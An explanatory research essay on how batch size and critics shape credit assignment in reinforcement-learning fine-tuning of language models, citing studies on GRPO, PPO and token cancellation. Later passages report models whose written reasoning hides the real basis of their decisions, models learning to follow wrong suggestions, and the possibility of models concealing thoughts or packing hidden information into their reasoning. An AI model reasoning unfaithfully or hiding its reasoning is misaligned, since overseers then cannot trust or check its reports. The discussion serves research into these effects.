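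The studies also differed in other ways. Chen and colleagues compared each reward total with the average at the same time step, a finer baseline than GRPO's single average per group. De Oliveira and colleagues updated PPO every 128 steps but updated GRPO only after complete episodes. HalfCheetah episodes normally last 1,000 steps, so PPO would have received almost eight times as many batches from the same budget. They also used a discount factor of 0.99 for PPO and no discounting for GRPO.

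One of their results contradicts the batch-size account. GRPO generally got worse when they increased the number of simulations from 8 to 64, even at an equal number of updates. They suspect this happened because large groups mix unrelated episodes, since each episode began from its own random state. But groups of eight also mixed unrelated episodes, and in the cosine model a larger batch never hurts, so something else in the set-up must have been responsible.

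For language models, the strong results for critics at moderate batch sizes fit the pattern. *VAPO* used B = 512. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a method using a pretrained critic with GRPO, both at B = 128, with responses of up to 128,000 tokens and the same protection against stale data. The critic-based method scored 97.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics test, using a code tool, compared with 93.5% for GRPO. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, it scored 29.8%, compared with 27.0%. A critic should help most when the batch is small and the responses are very long. But this training was asynchronous too, and the gap opened only after about 400 steps, so waiting for slow groups may again explain part of it.

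*Li²SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced that method without pretraining the critic and obtained a different ranking. Both methods were used to train a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a checker, in the same asynchronous system. Without tools, GRPO led by 11.1 points after 200 steps and by 1.7 after 500. With a code tool, GRPO led by 6.0 points after 100 steps, but the critic-based method led by 1.4 after 500.

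Bai and colleagues blame the slow start on the untrained critic. When the policy began to learn, the critic's explained variance was about −3 without tools and −5 with them, so its predictions were far worse than a constant. This cannot be the full explanation, because without tools the critic-based method fell behind only after about step 50, when explained variance was already positive. A critic can reach positive explained variance just by telling easy problems from hard ones, which a group baseline already does. Bai and colleagues then trained with groups of eight responses until the critic could rank right answers above wrong ones, and switched to one response per prompt. This version reached 67.0% without tools, against 63.6% for GRPO and 61.9% for the critic-based method without this initial training. The number of responses per update stayed constant through the switch, so the state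 of the critic can change which method performs better even at a fixed batch size.

Batch size doesn't explain training collapses well either. In the *Turn-PPO* experiments, Li and colleagues used 512 rollouts per batch and minibatches of 128 for Sokoban, both twice as large as for the online shop task. GRPO still crashed with both models on Sokoban, but in only one of three set-ups on the shop task. That set-up used long reasoning. To prevent the crash there, they tried removing the KL penalty, removing the division by the standard deviation, and spreading the same number of rollouts over more prompts. Only the last change helped, and it delayed the crash rather than preventing it.

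The PPO recipe also matters. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qi and colleagues' critic beat a group baseline at equal numbers of responses, while an earlier critic recipe stopped improving on AIME 2025 within the first 100 steps. The PPO runs in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* rescaled advantages over each batch, which Qi and colleagues' recipe avoids. A better recipe might keep the critic ahead at larger batches than in those runs.

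## How does batch size change which tokens get credit?

Without a critic, every token in a response gets the same advantage, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves for GRPO. Models trained this way still learn which steps matter, because each update combines the gradients from every response in the batch. If a phrase appears equally often in successes and failures, its gradients roughly cancel. In a small batch they often don't, so phrases that don't affect the outcome become more or less likely by chance.

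### Credit as a covariance

Suppose one logit controls whether the response to a prompt includes a certain pattern, such as a stock phrase. Let $X_i$ be 1 if response $i$ contains the pattern and 0 if not, and let $p$ be the probability that the policy includes it. The derivative of the log probability with respect to this logit is $X_i - p$. With the average reward $\bar R$ as the baseline, the batch gradient for the logit is

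$$\frac1B\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(X_i-p) \;=\; \frac1B\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(X_i-\bar X).$$

The two sides are equal because the deviations $R_i - \bar R$ sum to zero, so subtracting any constant from $X_i$ leaves the result unchanged. The right-hand side is the within-batch covariance between the pattern's presence and the reward.

Now suppose that the pattern appears in half of all responses and that half of all responses succeed. If the pattern raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, from 45% to 55%, its true covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.025. A useless pattern has a true covariance of zero, but in a batch of $B$ responses its measured covariance varies by chance, with a standard deviation of $0.25/\sqrt B$. Using a bell curve for the chance variation gives these figures:

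| | B = 16 | B = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected push on the useful pattern | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.0625 | 0.0078 |
| Useless patterns with a push larger than 0.025, up or down | 69% | 0.14% |
| Chance that the useful pattern becomes less likely | 34% | 0.07% |

If the responses contain 1,000 useless patterns of this kind, about 690 of them get a larger push in the small batch than the useful pattern gets on average. In the large batch, only one or two do.

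A useful pattern that appears in only 1% of responses needs about 26,000 responses to stand out from the noise as clearly as the common pattern does with 1,024.

*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes the same noise for a single token. It assumes that a response's advantage is the sum of contributions from its tokens. Each token's update then contains its own contribution plus those of all the other tokens, which the paper calls aliased credit. In a long response, the aliased credit has a much larger variance than the token's own contribution. It averages out over many responses if the other contributions are unrelated to the token.

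### Patterns that accompany success

The formula for the logit assumed the same $p$ for every response, but in practice $p$ depends on the text so far. Suppose a model tends to write "let me check" after careful work, and careful work raises the chance of success. Once the work is done, the phrase doesn't affect success, so the average update to the choice of the phrase is zero. The phrase still becomes more common, even with a larger batch, because training makes careful work more common.

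Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this trait hitchhiking. They show that the change in a trait's average level $T$ over one update follows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that depends only on the text, it reduces to

$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s),$$

where $s$ is the trait's score in a response and ω is the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The ratio ω reflects everything the update did, including the effects of clipping and the optimiser. The equation is therefore exact, but it accounts for a change afterwards and does not forecast it.

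They tested it on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with GRPO on four-option arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The final model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test if the suggestions had been right at least half the time during training, but not if they had been right 10% or 25% of the time. The covariance estimates came within 0.033 of the measured change.

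This correlation was real, because following a suggestion that is right half the time beats random guessing, which is right a quarter of the time. A larger batch would therefore have reinforced the habit more reliably. The experiment used 128 responses per update throughout.

### Many small updates also average out noise

One objection to comparing one batch of 16 with one batch of 1,024 is that a run with $B$ = 16 takes 64 updates for every 1,024 responses. If each step is 1/64 as long, the total movement averages over the same number of responses, so the noise is 0.0625/√64 = 0.0078, the same as in the large batch. Over the 64 updates, the push on the useful pattern adds up 64-fold, while the accidental pushes, which differ from batch to batch, add up only about eightfold.

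The objection is largely right, and it fits a finding by Li and colleagues at Tencent. Once they had adjusted the learning rate, accuracy depended on the number of responses, not on the batch size, over a wide range of batch sizes. Small batches can misplace credit permanently only if something stops the early accidents from averaging out.

One possible explanation is that the policy generates its own training data. Suppose it solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 20% of the time, both methods always succeed, and everything else fails. The exact gradient for each method's logit is the method's probability times its reward minus the average reward, or 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15 for A and 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.10 for B. A's lead therefore grows although B is just as good. If luck in the first few updates created the lead, training preserves it. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation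 effects on rl dynamics* illustrates such "rich-get-richer dynamics" with a simple simulation.

A useless pattern has no such feedback, because its true covariance with success is zero at any frequency. But the reward doesn't move the pattern back towards its original frequency either. A KL penalty does, but many reasoning set-ups omit it. Even a harmful pattern can become hard to remove once it is common. If a pattern lowers success by 10 points, its covariance is −0.025 when it appears in half of responses but about −0.001 when it appears in 99% of them, so the correction is 25 times weaker.

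The optimiser can turn small accidental gradients into large updates at the start of training. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that Adam's first step depends almost entirely on the sign of each weight's gradient, so a weight with a tiny accidental gradient moves as far as one with a large, well-supported gradient. If a single weight controlled the useful pattern in the example, it would move a full step in the wrong direction 34% of the time at $B$ = 16. Many runs start with a very low learning rate, which shrinks these first steps, and Adam soon has more past gradients to scale its steps by.

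Clipping limits an accident only within one batch. The next batch resets the reference point, so whatever change remains becomes the new starting point.

All these effects depend on how far the policy moves between batches, so they depend on the learning rate as well as on $B$. Small batches are riskiest when the learning rate stays as high as it was for large ones, because credit assigned by chance then moves the policy further before later batches can outweigh it.

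### Errors inside correct answers

In *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for misplaced credit in real responses from the first 50 GRPO updates of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They used Claude Opus 5.5 to mark local errors, such as corrupted formulas or stray words in another language, in responses with positive advantages. The errors persisted, with between 1,942 and 3,119 erroneous tokens at each checkpoint. But this count covers only the positive side of the covariance. Similar errors in failed responses receive negative credit, and the count does not show which side was larger.

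They also built an artificial task in which the right action at each step is known. Giving each step credit for its own reward worked better than giving all steps the same credit. The gap widened with longer sequences, rarer good actions and smaller groups, as the covariance account predicts. The test compares the rewards the two rules achieved, so it shows the harm from shared credit but not which actions gained from it.

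Their remedy, TACO, reduces the positive credit of tokens that are much less likely than the policy's typical choice in that context, and leaves negative credit unchanged. For example, where the policy is fairly sure of the next token (an entropy of 0.5), a token with probability 0.0001 keeps about 11% of its positive credit. With a checker, average accuracy over eight test sets rose by two to three points on each of four models. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 28.6% to 31.8%. Reducing credit for randomly chosen tokens instead gave only 27.0%, so the gain depended on which tokens lost credit.

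TACO biases the gradient, though. If a rare but harmless token appears equally often in successes and failures, TACO now lowers its probability more than it raises it. The improvement may therefore come from discouraging rare tokens in general, in addition to any correction of accidental credit.

### What a critic changes

An accurate critic can avoid crediting a useless pattern using a single response, while a group baseline needs a large batch to do so. At λ = 0, the critic gives the pattern no credit because the predicted value is the same before and after it.

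An inaccurate critic can give credit to a useless pattern. If the useless pattern in the example raises the critic's prediction by 0.1, perhaps because it sounds confident, its average push at λ = 0 is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025. A pattern that really raised success by 10 percentage points would get the same push. Noise may hide this false credit for a while in a small batch, but in a batch of 1,024 the false credit is as dependable as true credit would be.

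If the critic stays too optimistic for the next 100 tokens or so, raising λ to 0.95 removes little of the false credit, whereas λ = 1 removes it on average.

Finer credit has another risk when the score comes from a learned reward model. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that human preferences apply to whole responses or sentences, so dividing a noisy score among single tokens can amplify its errors. Their method divides the score among sentences by replacing each one with alternative versions and checking how the score changes. It then makes a limited adjustment among the tokens within each sentence. They report steadier training and competitive agreement with preferences.

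### The cancellation hypothesis

To study how a batch distributes credit without a critic, Cheng and colleagues recorded every token's probability before and after a single GRPO update. Nearly half of the tokens' probabilities moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, which the paper calls token flipping. The share of tokens that became more likely was very similar in successful and failed responses. Token flipping largely disappeared when the update used only successful responses.

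The explanation is that tokens share weights. Write $g_j$ for the gradient of token $j$'s log probability, $A_k$ for the advantage of token $k$, η for the learning rate and $N$ for the number of tokens in the batch. For a small step of plain gradient ascent,

$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\Big(A_j\,\|g_j\|^2 + \sum_{k\neq j} A_k\, g_j\cdot g_k\Big).$$

The first term is the effect of the token's own advantage. The sum is the effect of all the other tokens, and it can outweigh the first term.

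To find which pairs of tokens influence each other, Cheng and colleagues looked at the gradient of the output layer alone. There the product $g_j \cdot g_k$ splits into the similarity of the two hidden states and the similarity of the two prediction errors. If both positions hold the same token, and the policy gave it probabilities $\pi_j$ and $\pi_k$, the second factor is

$$(1-\pi_j)(1-\pi_k).$$

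This is 0.49 for two occurrences with probability 0.3 each, and 0.0025 for two with probability 0.95 each. Different tokens usually have little influence on each other, so coupling is strongest between occurrences of the same token to which the policy gave low probability.

Cheng and colleagues supported this with a masking test. They left selected tokens out of an update and compared a candidate token's new probability with its probability after the full update. Randomly selected tokens had raised the candidate's probability in about 50% of cases, as expected from chance. Identical, low-confidence tokens had raised it in 75%, and dropping either condition weakened the effect. Updating only the output layer gave nearly the same figures as updating the whole network. The test used plain gradient descent with a high learning rate, because Adam's first step would have hidden differences in size,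 so coupling may work somewhat differently in ordinary training.

The paper therefore proposes the cancellation hypothesis, in which tokens that successful and failed responses share receive opposing pushes that cancel, while tokens more typical of success keep a net upward push. This extends the covariance formula to the same token in different contexts.

Two tests examined which tokens remain after cancellation. In the first, an update from successful responses alone mostly boosted formatting and template tokens, while the full GRPO update gave more of the boost to content words and the connecting words of an argument. Noise may explain more of this difference than it seems to. With rewards of 0 and 1, training on successes alone is essentially a policy gradient without a baseline. For any one prompt, a baseline leaves the average gradient's direction unchanged, so with enough responses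 the template tokens should cancel in both updates. Cheng and colleagues also measured the changes on the same responses that produced the update, and training on successes tends to raise the probability of most of the tokens they contain.

In the second test, they estimated each token's worth by comparing 256 continuations sampled from just after the token with 256 sampled from just before it. Boosted tokens were worth more on average than suppressed ones, in both successful and failed responses. The gap was largest among the 40% of tokens where the policy was least certain.

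They then varied the batch size from 16 to 96 and, separately, the number of responses per prompt from one to eight. The gap grew in both cases, and it grew most for the most valuable quarter of tokens. This is the closest we have to a direct answer on how batch size affects token credit, and it agrees with the covariance account. The gap is on the order of thousandths, so measuring it requires averaging over many tokens. Larger batches also had more responses per update, so the comparison doesn't show whether several small updates would have reached the same result.

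The experiment used GRPO and a mathematics checker. No study seems to have varied the batch size and measured token credit directly in RLHF with a learned reward model, with or without a critic.

### Which responses share an update

If cancellation matters, so does which responses share a minibatch. Cheng and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 128 prompts, then split the 1,024 responses into four minibatches. Random splitting puts about two responses to each prompt in a minibatch. If four of the eight responses were right, two picked at random are both right or both wrong 43% of the time, and then nothing from that prompt cancels in that step.

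Later minibatches contain the missing responses, so the objection about small updates applies here too. The paper argues that the policy has changed by then, so the later updates cannot restore the cancellation exactly. That is true, but the paper's argument doesn't establish how much of the cancellation is lost. In a more direct test, the researchers put all the successful responses in some minibatches and all the failures in others, and training became clearly worse. However, this split is far more extreme than those produced by random splitting.

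They proposed two changes. One keeps all responses to a prompt in the same minibatch. The other collects responses until successes and failures are both well represented, and discards the surplus. These are the average accuracies over six mathematics test sets:

| Model | Ordinary GRPO | Prompts kept together | Balanced rewards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8% | 42.3% | 40.5% | 45.0% |
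| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9% | 33.7% | 35.5% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1% | 50.2% | 50.1% | 50.8% |

(The paper prints 42.4% for balanced rewards on the first model, but its six scores average 40.5%.)

The largest gain is on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose ordinary GRPO run collapsed, so that gain mainly measures stability. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the two changes together add 1.7 points. Balancing also discards responses, so each update may require more sampling. Keeping prompts together needs no extra sampling, but it reduces the number of different prompts in each minibatch. It still helped, which suggests that noise between responses to the same prompt was the bigger problem in these runs.

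### Reasoning text that serves no purpose

Models trained with automatic checkers sometimes write reasoning that seems irrelevant to their answers or is even incoherent. In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Caleb Biddulph (2025) proposes that much of it is left over from earlier in training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever text appeared in successful responses, including text that helped at first and text that merely accompanied success. Once the model learns to find the answer without this text, the text has no covariance with reward, so on average training neither strengthens nor removes it.

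In his main example, from *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO to judge loan applications. The correct answer was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. The model learned to do so 99.5% of the time, but its written reasoning never gave nationality as a factor. Instead, it might treat a small deficit as unimportant for a Canadian but as a serious risk for an American.

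For Biddulph's post, Arditi forced the trained model to answer immediately. It was still right 73.6% of the time with the original instructions and 81.3% with instructions that did not ask for reasoning. Guessing would give 50%. Biddulph concludes that the reasoning is mostly vestigial and attributes the drop in accuracy to the unfamiliar format.

Another test in the original study supports the opposite conclusion. The researchers kept the written reasoning fixed, swapped the applicant's nationality in the prompt and asked for the recommendation again. About 85% of recommendations stayed the same, so the answer depended mostly on the text. When the model could add more reasoning first, 75% stayed the same. A reader's comment on the study suggests that both results could be true if the model decides early, writes a justification, and then infers the decision from that justification. In that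 case, the text explains the decision poorly but still helps produce the answer.

The loan study also provides evidence for the covariance account. Arditi and colleagues repeated the training with other secret rules, based on features such as income, age or education. Before training, they measured whether responses that used the relevant feature in their reasoning were correct more often than other responses. Training tended to make the model cite the feature more when they were, and less when they were correct less often. The changes were modest, and another language model judged whether a response "used" a feature.

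Useless text should be less common if training penalises length. In the discussion under his post, Biddulph agrees that a length penalty would probably remove it, but he worries that it would also encourage models to pack hidden information into fewer words.

Accidental credit is only one possible cause of strange reasoning text. 1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, lists six, with predictions that could separate them:

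| Possible cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| A more efficient private language | Removing the odd words lowers accuracy a lot |
| Accidental by-products of successful responses | Removing them costs little or nothing |
| Filler that breaks up repetitive thinking | Odd words come in long runs, and removing them costs something |
| Hiding thoughts from human readers | Odd words are more common when someone may be reading |
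| Random drift away from ordinary language | Penalising odd words costs no accuracy |
| Clashes between learned habits | Odd words appear mainly on unusual questions |

Some evidence counts against hiding. OpenAI's o3 model used the word "marinade" 8,344 times as often as it appears in ordinary text when working on science puzzles, and 6,943 times as often on alignment tests, where there was more reason to expect a reader. Random drift is also unlikely to be the full explanation, because penalising mixed languages slightly lowered the performance of DeepSeek's R1.

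According to a Meta paper on training a coding model, quoted in a comment under the post, gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer early in training, but can increase later when some responses that contain it happen to succeed. This is consistent with accidental credit. One could test this explanation by training the same model at several batch sizes on equal numbers of responses and counting the odd words. If luck in small batches causes them, they should be rarer with larger batches, at least when the learning rate is the same.

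### When the reward favours the word

A strange habit can also come from the reward itself. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response nearly 80 times that of ChatGPT's other responses.

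The reward for the personality gave higher scores to outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other outputs for the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. The outputs differed in other ways too, so part of the preference may have been for the playful style around the word. Either way, the word covaried with reward, and training with a larger batch would have estimated that covariance more precisely and reinforced the word more steadily.

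The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy instructions, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training. Coupling between identical tokens in different contexts could explain this spread, although OpenAI did not test that explanation. Later training made the habit worse because OpenAI reused model outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and many of them mentioned the creatures. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool Codex to curb mentions of goblins.
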